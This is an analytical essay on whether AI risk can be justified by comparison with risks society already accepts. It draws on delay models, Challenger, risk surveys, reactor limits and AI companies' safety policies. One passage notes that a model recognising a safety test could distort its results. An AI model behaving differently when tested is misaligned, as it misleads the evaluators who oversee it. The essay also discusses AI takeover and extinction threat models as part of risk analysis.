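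Even if AI would bring lasting safety, people could build it later, when it might be safer. The same commenter thinks that literal extinction from anything other than AI is very unlikely for decades, and favours a coordinated pause of at least that long. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) finds that delaying superintelligence lowers total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with other risks, and raises it otherwise.

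How much risk from AI is acceptable depends on how quickly safety improves. Bostrom cites a simple model by Damon Binder in which the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by no more than the year's other dangers would lower it. Suppose safety research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, and the other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. When the risk from AI is 5%, waiting a year removes half a percentage point of risk and adds about a tenth of a point, so waiting is better. The two amounts are equal when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. Launching at a 5% risk might be better than never building AI, but still be a mistake because a safer launch was available later.

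The answer changes if ordinary deaths during the wait are counted. Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years on average implies about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year. Replacing the 0.1% with 2.5% raises the break-even risk to about 20%. The twentyfold difference depends on whether the survival that counts is humanity's or that of the people now alive. Bostrom counts ordinary deaths, but he still doesn't recommend launching at once in every case. When the initial risk is high, the best choice in his models is often to wait, usually for less than ten years. He expects delay to be most useful once developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers could then study the system itself.

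Delay has its own risks if dangerous AI systems already exist. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that a pause stops the danger of moving to stronger systems but not that of running existing ones. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) explains that slowing down is in one respect worse than pausing, because developers still take all the same steps and spend longer at each dangerous level. The extra time helps only if people use it to make AI safer.

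If they do, the gain could be large. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the rapid development of AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows it down. A year of safety research in the model cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of its original level. If that year came before the rapid development began and was itself safe, the 75% would fall to about 39%. Gan starts from the same 75% and considers a developer that first uses all its computing power for safety research, then repeats the original path to stronger AI while using its spare computing power for more safety work. In the least favourable case that the plan can handle, the risk falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

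These figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. The 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan writes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Still, the gain from waiting could be much smaller and lower the overall risk. At 7.4% a century, the dangers other than AI are about 0.08% a year. If a year of research lowered the risk from AI by even one percentage point, it would reduce extinction risk by roughly twelve times as much as the wait added, provided that AI development didn't make those other dangers worse in the meantime.

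### What evidence would settle the question

Of the missing measurements, progress in safety research may be the easiest to start tracking. Developers could give successive models the same tests for dangerous behaviour and record how much each safety method reduces failures at a given level of ability. If failures fell steadily as models became more capable, that would strengthen the case for a short delay and weaken the case for a very long one. A model that recognises a test could distort the result, so researchers would also need evidence from ordinary use.

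Researchers can also partly observe whether AI lowers the other risks. For pandemics, they could compare how much AI helps people detect a new virus and make a vaccine with how much it helps someone create the virus. For nuclear war, they could look at whether AI makes warning systems more reliable or gives leaders less time to think. The formula requires two estimates for the same period, one with AI and one without it, but published lists usually give only one. Those estimates would also need updating as the risks change. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed four of the biggest risks about five years after finishing the text of *The Precipice*, because the risks had changed.

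The hope that AI would end later risks is much harder to test, because nobody can check in advance that the next thousand years will be safe. Its defenders would have to show how AI could keep the danger low, for example by letting rival states verify that neither was building a forbidden weapon. They would also have to explain why weaker AI that was less likely to kill everyone couldn't do the same. If it could, it would make sense to build the weaker system first.

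## Whether the risks we live with were rightly accepted

If a new risk and an old one are alike in every way that matters, consistency requires the same verdict on both. That may mean accepting the new risk or ceasing to accept the old one.

With cigarettes, it would have been right to stop accepting the old risk. In 1978 about 34% of Americans smoked. A company with a new product that was just as pleasant and just as deadly could have pointed out that society accepted cigarettes, but that would have been a better reason to act against smoking than to approve the product. By 2011 the smoking rate had fallen to 19%, according to figures cited by Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*

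Which of the two conclusions to draw depends on how well each verdict is supported apart from the comparison. Suppose that before comparing the risks, someone thinks, on separate grounds, that there is a 70% chance that the old risk is acceptable and a 10% chance that the new one is. If the comparison shows that the two risks must have the same verdict, either both are acceptable (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07) or neither is (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27). The chance that both are acceptable is then 0.07 / 0.34, or about 21%. The comparison has raised the probability that the new risk is acceptable from 10% to 21% and lowered the probability for the old one from 70% to 21%. If the starting figures were 95% for the old risk and 30% for the new one, the same calculation would give 89%, and the comparison would support accepting both.

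Someone who argues from a precedent needs good reason to think the precedent was right. The fact that society lives with a risk is such a reason only if society accepted the risk in a way that tends to produce right answers.

Removing an existing risk is also often more disruptive than declining a new one. A town might keep an old chemical plant because closing it would put 2,000 people out of work, and it can refuse to let anyone build an identical plant without contradicting itself.

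### Risks that nobody weighed

Societies often live with risks that nobody properly weighed. Sometimes nobody knew how large the risk was, as when American officials licensed the first nuclear reactors.

In other cases, the people exposed to a risk had no say in accepting it. Few of those who lived under the nuclear arsenals of the Cold War had chosen to. Tolerance of such a risk reflects the priorities of the people who made the decision, and they may have gained more from the risk or had better shelters than everyone else.

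A risk can also persist when everyone wants it gone, because no one can stop it alone. Suppose ten companies share a river that supplies everyone's drinking water, and each runs a process with a 0.1% yearly chance of poisoning it. The total risk is about 1% a year. If one company gives up the process, the total falls only to about 0.9%, and it may not fall at all if rivals take over that company's customers. All ten owners might vote for a ban that bound everyone, yet none would stop first. An analyst relying on revealed preferences would conclude that the owners found a 1% risk acceptable.

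Finally, people may run a risk for years without a disaster and mistake their luck for safety. This mistake is hard to notice at the time, because they may be watching the danger closely and believe they understand it.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. Engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F that morning. NASA had also kept flying the shuttle even though engineers had found gas damage on the O-rings after several earlier flights.

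The physicist Richard Feynman described NASA's reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident. When the shuttle had flown with a risk and survived, officials often treated that as an argument that it was safe to accept the same risk again. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

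The shuttle's first 24 flights, all completed without a loss, were weak evidence that it was safe. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100,000 per flight, while the working engineers put it at roughly one in 100. The safe record was almost certain if the managers were right, but it also had a 79% chance (0.99²⁴) if the engineers were right, so it favoured the managers' estimate by a factor of only about 1.3. Even if one flight in ten ended in disaster, there would be an 8% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

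Earlier flights had also produced warnings, which officials read as reassurance. On one flight, hot gas had eaten a third of the way through the radius of a seal. In a test, a seal had failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman answered that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was designed for, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The designers of the seals had not expected any erosion, and nobody understood why it was worse on some flights than on others.

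NASA's managers and engineers followed their own procedures before the Challenger disaster, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this in the records, though she had expected to find recklessness. In *System Effects*, she explains how they still went wrong. When flights with little or no damage followed one with damaged seals, engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Some of the worst damage followed conditions so unusual that they didn't expect it to happen again. Eventually the damage became so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. NASA did halt flights for problems it recognised as a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it wouldn't delay the schedule for a fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

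Seventeen years later the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another crew of seven, after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing during launch. Foam had been coming off the fuel tank for years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that in both cases the first decision to fly with the damage "established a precedent". Engineers then added each worse case to the range they considered normal, which stretched like "an elastic waistband". After a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters in October 2002, managers put off the deadline for dealing with the problem until after Columbia's flight.

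The Board disagreed with Feynman on one point, his comparison of NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. A player knows that the next shot may be fatal, but NASA's staff did not see their decisions that way, so the Board thought the comparison was possible only in hindsight. If the Board is right, the case is more troubling for anyone who relies on precedents, because a sincere and orderly organisation can also drift into accepting a risk it would have refused at the start.

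*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes that Vaughan wrote most of the chapter in which the Board agrees with her, so that agreement is not independent confirmation. We also can't tell from two disasters how often it is a mistake to live with a defect, because every shuttle mission had faults in many parts and most of them never destroyed anything. The case does show that a formal review may add very little. NASA's review had four levels, was open to all and was designed to be adversarial, but the reviewers relied on the project's own engineers for information and approved the flights.

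A run of AI releases without a catastrophe would be even weaker evidence of safety than the shuttle's 24 flights. NASA flew much the same machine each time, whereas developers usually release a new model because it can do more than the last one.

### Asking people what they accept

Starr assumed that society had already reached a good balance between risk and benefit. One way to check is to ask people. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues published a survey of 76 people, drawn from the League of Women Voters in Oregon and members' husbands. It covered 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Respondents judged whether the present risk of each was too high, acceptable, or lower than it needed to be. Those who didn't choose "acceptable" also estimated how many times safer or riskier the activity or technology should be.

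The instructions defined a risk as acceptable if making the activity safer would not be worth the cost, and as too high if it called for serious action, such as a law restricting the activity. By this fairly demanding standard, people thought half of the risks they judged were too high.

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey online in August 2013, keeping the wording as close to the original as they could. They recruited 83 Americans and dropped eight who were clearly not reading the instructions, which left 75 people and 2,250 judgements.

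| Judgement of the present risk | 1978 survey | 2013 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Could be riskier | 10% | 7.7% |
| Acceptable | 40% | 66.4% |
| Too risky | 50% | 25.8% |

The 1978 result counts against Starr's view that society had found the right balance, because people wanted serious action on half of the list. The Oregon group was liberal and environmentally minded, so it may have been harder to satisfy than most Americans. But Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a review from the early 1980s, that other surveys also found people judging most current risks unacceptably high. They took this as a sign that people were dissatisfied with how markets and regulators had balanced risks and benefits. They did find some support for Starr's idea that people tolerate more risk from activities they consider very beneficial.

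The 2013 result looks more favorable to the status quo, though it is hard to say why opinion changed. Fox-Glassman and Weber think the most likely reason is that many of the risks had fallen. The US gun death rate, for example, fell from a peak of 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011, although it later rose again. If they are right, Starr's process of trial and correction was working but far from finished in 1978. A regulator who had used that year's risks as a benchmark would have preserved levels that society was about to reduce.

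People may also have grown used to the risks, a possible cause that Fox-Glassman and Weber mention. This would be closer to what happened at NASA. It would produce the same results in the table, so the two surveys can't separate the explanations. The surveys used small groups that were very different from each other, and Fox-Glassman and Weber warn against making more than rough comparisons between them.

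The later survey also gives little support to the premise that only the size of a risk matters. People rated handguns the riskiest item on the list, yet their average answer was that the risk was about right. They rated motor vehicles less risky but wanted them five to eight times safer. These averages can mislead because the study used the geometric mean. If one person wants handguns to be ten times safer and another would allow ten times the risk, the geometric mean of their answers is the present level of risk, which neither of them considers right.

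Surveys show which risks people are willing to accept, but people can be wrong to do so, particularly if they misjudge the danger. Nuclear weapons were not on the list in either year, so the results don't show whether people accept the risk most often cited as a precedent for tolerating risk from AI.

### Compton's three in a million

Somebody reportedly set a limit in advance for one risk of human extinction. During the Second World War, some of the scientists building the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's main laboratories, discussed this with the writer Pearl Buck. According to the account she published in 1959, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and calculation put it slightly lower. AI Impacts' *When scientists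 consider whether their research will end the world* calculates that, with 2.3 billion people alive, a chance of three in a million comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations.

It isn't certain that Compton set any such limit, because the story is second-hand and the number varies between tellings. The science writer John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Hans Bethe led the theoretical physicists on the bomb project at Los Alamos. In a published letter quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he wrote that there had never been such a probability and that ignition was "simply impossible".

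But Compton lived for three years after Buck's article and never disputed it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* infers that he probably did say what Buck reported, since he could easily have corrected a misunderstanding. Compton and Bethe may also both have been telling the truth, since Compton could have set a limit of three in a million even if nobody ever calculated a probability to compare with it.

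The physics makes that quite likely. To find out whether the air would burn, the scientists compared how fast nuclear reactions would heat it with how fast it would lose the heat. They found that the heat would escape too quickly for the reaction to spread. That result leaves only the chance that the analysis is mistaken. The Los Alamos report on the question acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. Nobody had a method for showing that this remaining chance was below three in a million.

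Even if Buck's account is accurate, Compton's limit is a poor guide to what society accepts, because a small number of scientists and officials made the decision in secret. Bethe (1946) mentions "much public discussion" of the danger and calls the concern "very well taken", but he was writing eight months after the first test. The case for running the risk had also weakened by the time of the test. The scientists had feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and Germany had surrendered two months earlier, although the war with Japan went on.

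Some later scientists were more careful about claiming the right to decide. In 1999 a group of physicists calculated upper bounds on the chance that a new particle collider would destroy the Earth. They called these bounds "a comfortable margin of error" in the first version of their paper, but in the final version they wrote that they were not trying to decide how large a risk was acceptable.

People now cite Compton's limit mostly to criticise AI developers. AI Impacts points out that Compton, even though he feared a Nazi victory, reportedly set a limit far below the risk that AI researchers estimate. In a survey, the median researcher gave a 5% to 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. But if Compton's limit is too doubtful to justify a new risk of three in a million, it can't by itself condemn a larger one either.

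### Strict limits can be mistakes too

Defenders of AI can reply that society can be wrong to refuse a risk as well as to accept one, so every limit that critics use is open to question. Some strict limits, such as the one for aircraft failures, rest partly on convention. A critic who dismisses the tolerance of nuclear weapons as an accident of history therefore can't assume that aviation rules are correct merely because they are strict.

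This is a good reply to anyone who trusts only the precedents that suit them. It doesn't make all precedents equal, though, because some have a much better history than others. Regulators published the aircraft rules, the industry has tested them over decades of flying, and passengers who find flying too dangerous can usually stay at home, but none of this applies to nuclear arsenals.

The two arguments also differ in how wrong their benchmarks can be before the arguments fail. At Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year, AI would exceed the German limit for new transport systems a thousandfold. If that limit were a hundred times too strict, AI would still exceed the corrected limit tenfold. The argument that AI is acceptable because it is no more dangerous than nuclear weapons may have no such margin. If the two risks are equal and society tolerates even slightly too much nuclear risk, the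 argument fails. It would have more margin if AI's risk were a thousandth of the nuclear risk.

Bostrom's example of the heart patient shows that a wide margin doesn't make up for leaving out the benefits. AI also wouldn't become acceptable if no precedent counted. People would then have to weigh its benefits, dangers and alternatives directly, and neither side could argue from the risks we already accept.

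### Which tolerances deserve weight

Few people would want to discard every precedent, since some of them contain hard-won knowledge. The ways in which tolerance goes wrong suggest what to look for. A tolerance deserves more weight the more of these conditions it meets:

1. The people who accepted the risk had a fair idea of its size.
2. Critics could argue against it in public before the decision.
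3. The people exposed to it, or representatives they could vote out, agreed to it and could have refused.
4. Reviewers who did not depend on the project for money or information have examined it again since.
5. After that scrutiny, people who could have ended the risk at a bearable cost chose to keep it.

The last condition excludes risks like the poisoned river, which persist because nobody can end them alone. The fourth condition would have excluded NASA's reviews. AI Impacts recounts that the physicist Adrian Kent proposed something similar after the collider dispute. Kent wanted scientists to agree on acceptable limits well before any dangerous experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part.

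Meeting all five conditions doesn't prove that a risk is acceptable, since a well-informed public can still choose badly, and failing them doesn't prove that it is unacceptable. If Bethe was right that the atmosphere could not ignite, the first atomic test posed no danger of igniting it, however poor the procedure for approving the test.

Genetic engineering meets more of the conditions than most technologies. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues who feared that the bacteria might escape persuaded him to stop. In 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments, and they did. The next year scientists, lawyers and policymakers met at Asilomar, California, with 12 journalists invited. They allowed most of the work to resume under strict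 rules and prohibited the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health then made the rules a condition of funding. Even this case does not fully meet two of the conditions, because the public had little direct say and nobody knew the size of the risk at first.

Over the following decades, regulators relaxed many of the rules because the experiments had mostly proved safe. NASA had also relaxed its standards after years without a disaster. But the biologists had seen little sign of the harm they feared, while NASA's engineers kept finding damaged seals.

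## How the choice of comparison decides the answer

Even among the best-supported precedents, there are many to choose from, and their figures differ. The table gives some American figures for engineering failures and pollution. The reactor figures come from the NRC, and the other three come from the list in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*. The last column gives each figure as a yearly rate, assuming a 70-year lifetime.

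| What the figure limits | Figure | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year | 1 in 100,000 |
| Any large release (1986 guideline) | 1 in a million per reactor each year | 1 in a million |
| Failure of a bridge | about 1 in 4,300 over 75 years | 1 in 320,000 |
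| Cancer from air pollutants, for someone living near a plant | 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime | 1 in 700,000 |
| Cancer from air pollutants, for the general public | 1 in a million over a lifetime | 1 in 70 million |

The highest yearly rate is about 7,000 times the lowest. The figures also limit different kinds of event. Core damage can ruin a reactor without killing anyone, as it did at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. A large early release happens before people nearby can evacuate, so it might kill some of them. The pollution figures limit one person's chance of getting cancer. The figures also differ in force. The NRC uses its reactor figures as benchmarks rather than licensing requirements because it decided in 1990 that risk estimates were too uncertain to be the basis for requirements.

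With so many figures available, someone who wants to call a new risk normal or outrageous can probably find an official number to support the claim.

### One AI risk, several verdicts

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people. An advocate of AI can point out that this equals the figure for core damage. A critic can reply that it is ten times the figure for a large early release, which is the better match because a release can kill people.

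The advocate then points out that the reactor figures apply to each reactor separately. If companies release 20 new models a year and each carries an equal share of the risk, each release has a 5 in a million chance of causing the catastrophe. That is a twentieth of the core damage figure and half the figure for a large early release, so AI passes both. Each release still fails the 1986 guideline, but it would pass if the advocate counted minor updates as releases and found more than 100 a year. The advocate could also count by the hour. If each of the 20 models runs all year, its risk is about 0.6 in a billion per hour, which is below the limit for a catastrophic aircraft failure.

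Changing the unit leaves AI as dangerous as before. The chance of a catastrophe this year is still 1 in 10,000, and the expected loss is still 100 lives.

The advocate can reasonably object that the first comparison set the whole AI industry against a single reactor. A country with 100 reactors, all exactly at the limits, would expect one damaged core per century and one large early release per thousand years. AI's yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is a tenth of the risk of such a release. So AI passes when we compare industry with industry, and also when we compare one AI release with one reactor.

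The right unit depends partly on who is exposed. A reactor mainly endangers its neighbours, few of whom live near a second one. A dangerous AI model might harm people anywhere, so each person is exposed to all 20 releases, and dividing the risk by 20 understates the risk each person faces.

In this example, though, even the total is a tiny risk for any one person. A hundred expected deaths a year among eight billion people is a risk of 1 in 80 million each, which is lower than the strictest figure in the table. A critic could set the 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe against that figure and conclude that AI is 7,000 times too dangerous, but this would compare the probability of a disaster with one person's chance of cancer. Comparing individual risks with each other corrects that mistake, but it doesn't settle the argument, because limits on individual risk don't account for a million people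 dying at once.

Reactor regulators have a way to stop people from getting a large risk approved in small pieces. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) describes a draft rule for changes that operators make to their plants. Each change would have to add less than 5 in ten million to the yearly chance of core damage, and the plant's total would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. An operator could split a large change into ten small ones to get under the first limit, but all ten would still count towards the second. The same two-part test would work for AI releases if someone set a limit on the total risk.

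### Which past to use

The 1-in-a-million figure for reactor accidents has had several meanings. According to the NRC's history, government staff suggested it in 1973 as a limit on the yearly chance of accidents that would expose people to more radiation than the rules on reactor sites allowed. In 1976 the advisory committee proposed the same number for accidents about as harmful as the crash of a mid-sized jet. In 1986 the NRC applied it to a "large release", without saying exactly how large.

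The NRC's staff spent years trying to define the term. They gave up in 1993 after finding that, with a limit of 1 in a million, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the agency's health goals, which allow a plant to add 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risks. In 1997 they proposed 1 in 100,000 for large early releases, which they had worked out from the health goal for early deaths. But the NRC has never revised its 1986 policy statement, so someone looking for the American limit on radioactive releases can quote either of two numbers that differ by a factor of ten. The looser number covers only early releases, which explains some of the gap, but a reader who sees just one of the numbers won't know that.

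Anyone comparing AI with nuclear power also has to choose between old reactors and new ones. Manufacturers of newer designs adopted a goal of 1 in 100,000 a year for core damage, ten times stricter than the 1 in 10,000 benchmark in the table. The NRC applauded them but declined to make the goal a requirement. It reports that estimated risks for new designs are at least ten times lower than for the reactors now operating. An AI developer who cites 1 in 10,000 as the risk society accepts from nuclear power is using a real benchmark, but reactor manufacturers have aimed for a much lower risk since the 1990s.

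Using the whole record avoids having to choose a period, but Apostolakis, a specialist in reactor risk, objects that statistics for all the world's reactors treat past, present and future ones as interchangeable and so have little value for regulatory decisions. The objection is stronger for AI, where a system from three years ago may have little in common with a new one. AI companies face a similar choice when they compare a new model with a baseline that changes as their rivals release better models.

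### How broad a category

Before comparing a hazard with anything, an analyst has to decide what the hazard includes. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, give the example of chlorine compounds. A regulator might assess dioxins, a narrow group, or the thousands of organochlorines, which would make chlorine itself the hazard. The Academies say this choice should draw on toxicology but also takes judgement. They also mention studies from the 1970s that compared coal with nuclear power but left out the option of slowing growth in electricity demand.

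A broader category usually has a larger total risk because it contains more sources, but its average risk may be lower if most of what it contains is harmless. Someone who wants AI to look safe can therefore use a narrow category when counting deaths and a broad one when calculating rates. For example, they could count only the deaths caused by one chatbot, which is a small part of the risk from AI, and then calculate the rate of harm across all software, most of which has never hurt anybody.

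Under the draft reactor rule, the width of a category could decide whether anyone studies a danger. The accompanying guidance says designers would generally not have to evaluate events that might start an accident but happen less than once in a million years. A kind of pipe failure that happens five times in a million years would need a safety assessment. If an analyst divided it into ten narrower kinds, each happening once in two million years, all ten would fall below the cut-off. The guidance calls for analysts to allow for uncertainty in the frequencies, which gives some protection. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised the related concern that another approved method, which counts whole sequences of events and uses different cut-offs, could cause confusion.

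For AI, the disagreement is often about what kind of thing it is. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects classes of past events that might indicate how likely superhuman AI is to wipe out humanity. Its estimates concern the size of the risk, not how much risk is acceptable, but the choice of category matters just as much. If superhuman AI resembles the other things people have feared might cause extinction, such as asteroids and engineered diseases, the average estimate for 50 years is about 0.005%. If it resembles the arrival of a far more intelligent species, the average is 6.7%, over 1,200 times as high, largely because so many large animals died out soon after humans reached them.

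### Which differences excuse a higher limit

People who defend unequal limits usually point to some feature that sets the hazards apart. The 1980 guide by Fischhoff and colleagues gives the example of asbestos in brake linings and hair dryers. American manufacturers stopped selling asbestos-lined hair dryers in 1979, while asbestos brake linings stayed on the market for decades. A defender could say that brakes prevent crashes, that a hair dryer blows air at the user's face, or that asbestos was harder to replace in brakes. Each of these might be a good reason, but Fischhoff and colleagues ask how many such features the analyst tried before one fitted.

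The number of features an analyst tries matters because irrelevant ones will sometimes fit by luck. Suppose three hazards have strict limits and three have loose ones, and a feature has nothing to do with the limits, so each hazard is equally likely to have it or lack it. The chance that the feature perfectly separates the two groups is 1 in 32. An analyst who tries 20 such features has a 47% chance of finding at least one that does. Readers may hear only about that one and take it as decent evidence that the feature matters.

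An analyst can also often use the same feature of a risk to explain either a loose limit or a strict one. Society might accept more of a familiar risk because people understand it and can protect themselves, or less because long experience has taught them how bad it is. A feature that could explain either limit gives no guidance on where to set the limit for AI.

Some features matter whether or not they help fit the data. Consent, for example, would matter even if regulators had never written a rule about it. Someone who says that AI deserves a looser limit because of its benefits should likewise be able to explain why benefits matter and apply the same allowance to other beneficial technologies, including those they dislike.

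### When critics of AI choose the precedents

Critics can select their cases too. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* compiles strict limits from many fields to argue that people are "too comfortable" with probabilities of human extinction far above the ones regulators allow for individual deaths. Most of the fields it lists have an explicit numerical standard. Looking for such standards is sensible, but it favours engineered products whose designers can make failure very rare at a bearable cost. The list omits driving. Roughly one American in 9,000 dies on the roads each year, slightly more than the 1 in 10,000 that the list gives as the American limit for core damage in a nuclear reactor.

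Some of its entries don't show what risk society tolerates. One is the threshold that particle physicists use before they announce a discovery, a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million that random noise would produce a signal as strong. This is a standard of evidence, and a mistake wouldn't kill anyone. Another is the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper found to have a 1 in 16 yearly chance of collapse. Engineers strengthened it at once, which shows that 1 in 16 was too high but not whether 1 in 1,000 would have been. The public didn't learn of the danger for years, so the case is also poor evidence of what the public would accept.

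The list also mixes units. The bridge figure of 1 in 320,000 applies to a single bridge, and the United States has over 600,000 bridges. If each only just met the target, about two would fail each year. A critic who compares the risk from one bridge with the risk from the whole AI industry mismatches units in the same way as the advocate who divides AI's risk among 20 releases.

The author's point that humanity would get no second chance after extinction doesn't depend on the choice of cases. It is a good argument for a stricter limit on AI than on bridges, though it doesn't establish how much stricter.

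### Fairer comparisons

One precaution is to state the rule for choosing precedents before looking at the numbers. An analyst might commit to using every hazard for which a US federal agency has published a numerical limit on the risk of death to people who did not choose that risk. This rule would exclude both mountaineering and the physicists' threshold, whichever side they helped. But experts already know many of the limits, so they can write a rule they expect to give the answer they want. It would be better if an advocate and a critic of AI agreed on the rule. They may find that difficult, because any rule based on published limits leaves out nuclear war, the precedent the advocate may most want to include.

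Analysts can also match hazards on features that they state and justify in advance. The American standard for buildings, as given in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, sorts failures by what the building is for, whether it would fail suddenly, and whether the damage would spread. The limit is about 1 in 8,000 a year for a storage shed that fails gradually without the damage spreading, and 1 in ten million for a hospital that fails suddenly with damage that spreads. A sudden and widespread AI catastrophe would resemble the hospital case more than the shed, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 would then be a thousand times too high.

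That comparison is better than picking a number from the table because the features are clearly related to how many people could escape. It still assumes that an AI catastrophe would be sudden, which people dispute, and that features chosen for buildings are the ones that matter for AI. Adding features makes the match closer but leaves fewer precedents. There may be no precedent for a hazard that is new, man-made, irreversible, highly beneficial and able to kill everyone.

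Reporting the full range of results makes it harder to hide a convenient choice. Freitas-Groff did this for the probability of extinction from AI by 2070, and got anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which reference classes were used and how they were combined. For the species comparison, switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean lowered the estimate from 6.7% to about 0.5%. Critics call the method "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that we can at least see which ones a person has to rely on to get a high or low number.

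The reply also works for limits on risk, except that averaging makes less sense there. Averaging several estimates of the same probability may give a better estimate, but averaging the limits for a shed and a hospital doesn't give a sensible limit for either. A range of limits is useful mainly for finding where the verdict changes, and anyone can stretch the range by adding a bad precedent at one end.

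The most practical check is to try a different precedent and a different unit and see whether the conclusion changes. For the hypothetical risk of 1 in 10,000, the conclusion depended on which row of the table we used and whether we counted industries, releases or people. A claim that such a risk is acceptable or unacceptable therefore needs some argument besides the comparison.

The result varies much less with Evan Hubinger's estimate of about a 1% chance each year of AI killing everyone. That is 100 times the core damage figure and about 90 times an American's yearly risk of dying on the roads. Dividing it among 20 releases leaves 5 in 10,000 for each, still five times the core damage figure. An advocate would have to count more than 100 releases a year to get below that figure, and everyone would still be exposed to all of them. A risk of this size could pass by comparison with nuclear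 war if war also has a yearly probability of 1% or more, but the argument would then depend entirely on that one precedent.

The estimate may be wrong. The top of Freitas-Groff's range, spread evenly over the years to 2070, is about 0.4% a year. That also exceeds every figure in the table, and even a twentieth of it exceeds the core damage figure. The bottom of the range is about 2 in a million a year, which is below the figures for core damage, large early releases and bridges but above the other three.

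## How AI safety policies compare new risk with existing risk

AI companies rarely mention nuclear war when they decide whether to release a model. They are more likely to compare it with other AI models, by estimating its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. If the baseline is a world where rivals have already released similar models, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Society already lives with the risk from our rivals' models.
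2. Our model would add little to that risk.
3. Releasing it is therefore acceptable.

This is the argument from accepted risk with other AI models as the precedent. Step 2 improves on the original argument, which compared the sizes of two risks but left out their total. But the conclusion still depends on the existing risk being acceptable. If a very useful model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.11%, people might reasonably tolerate it. A rise from 20% to 20.01% is just as small, but it leaves society with a risk that hardly anyone would accept.

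### What the companies' policies allow

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, the company may relax its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a model with similarly dangerous abilities and no comparable protection. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, quote the conditions. OpenAI must:

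- rigorously confirm what the rival has done
- judge that relaxing its safeguards would not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk of severe harm
- announce the change publicly
- keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but does little more. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attempts at misuse and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 51% and still meet the condition. Most of the protection has to come from the second condition, and before applying it, OpenAI would have to decide how large an increase in risk is meaningful.

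These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity ability.

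Anthropic used to have a similar clause in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". But it also let Anthropic lower those safeguards if a rival crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that the risk Anthropic added would then be small.

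Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect in July no longer commits the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

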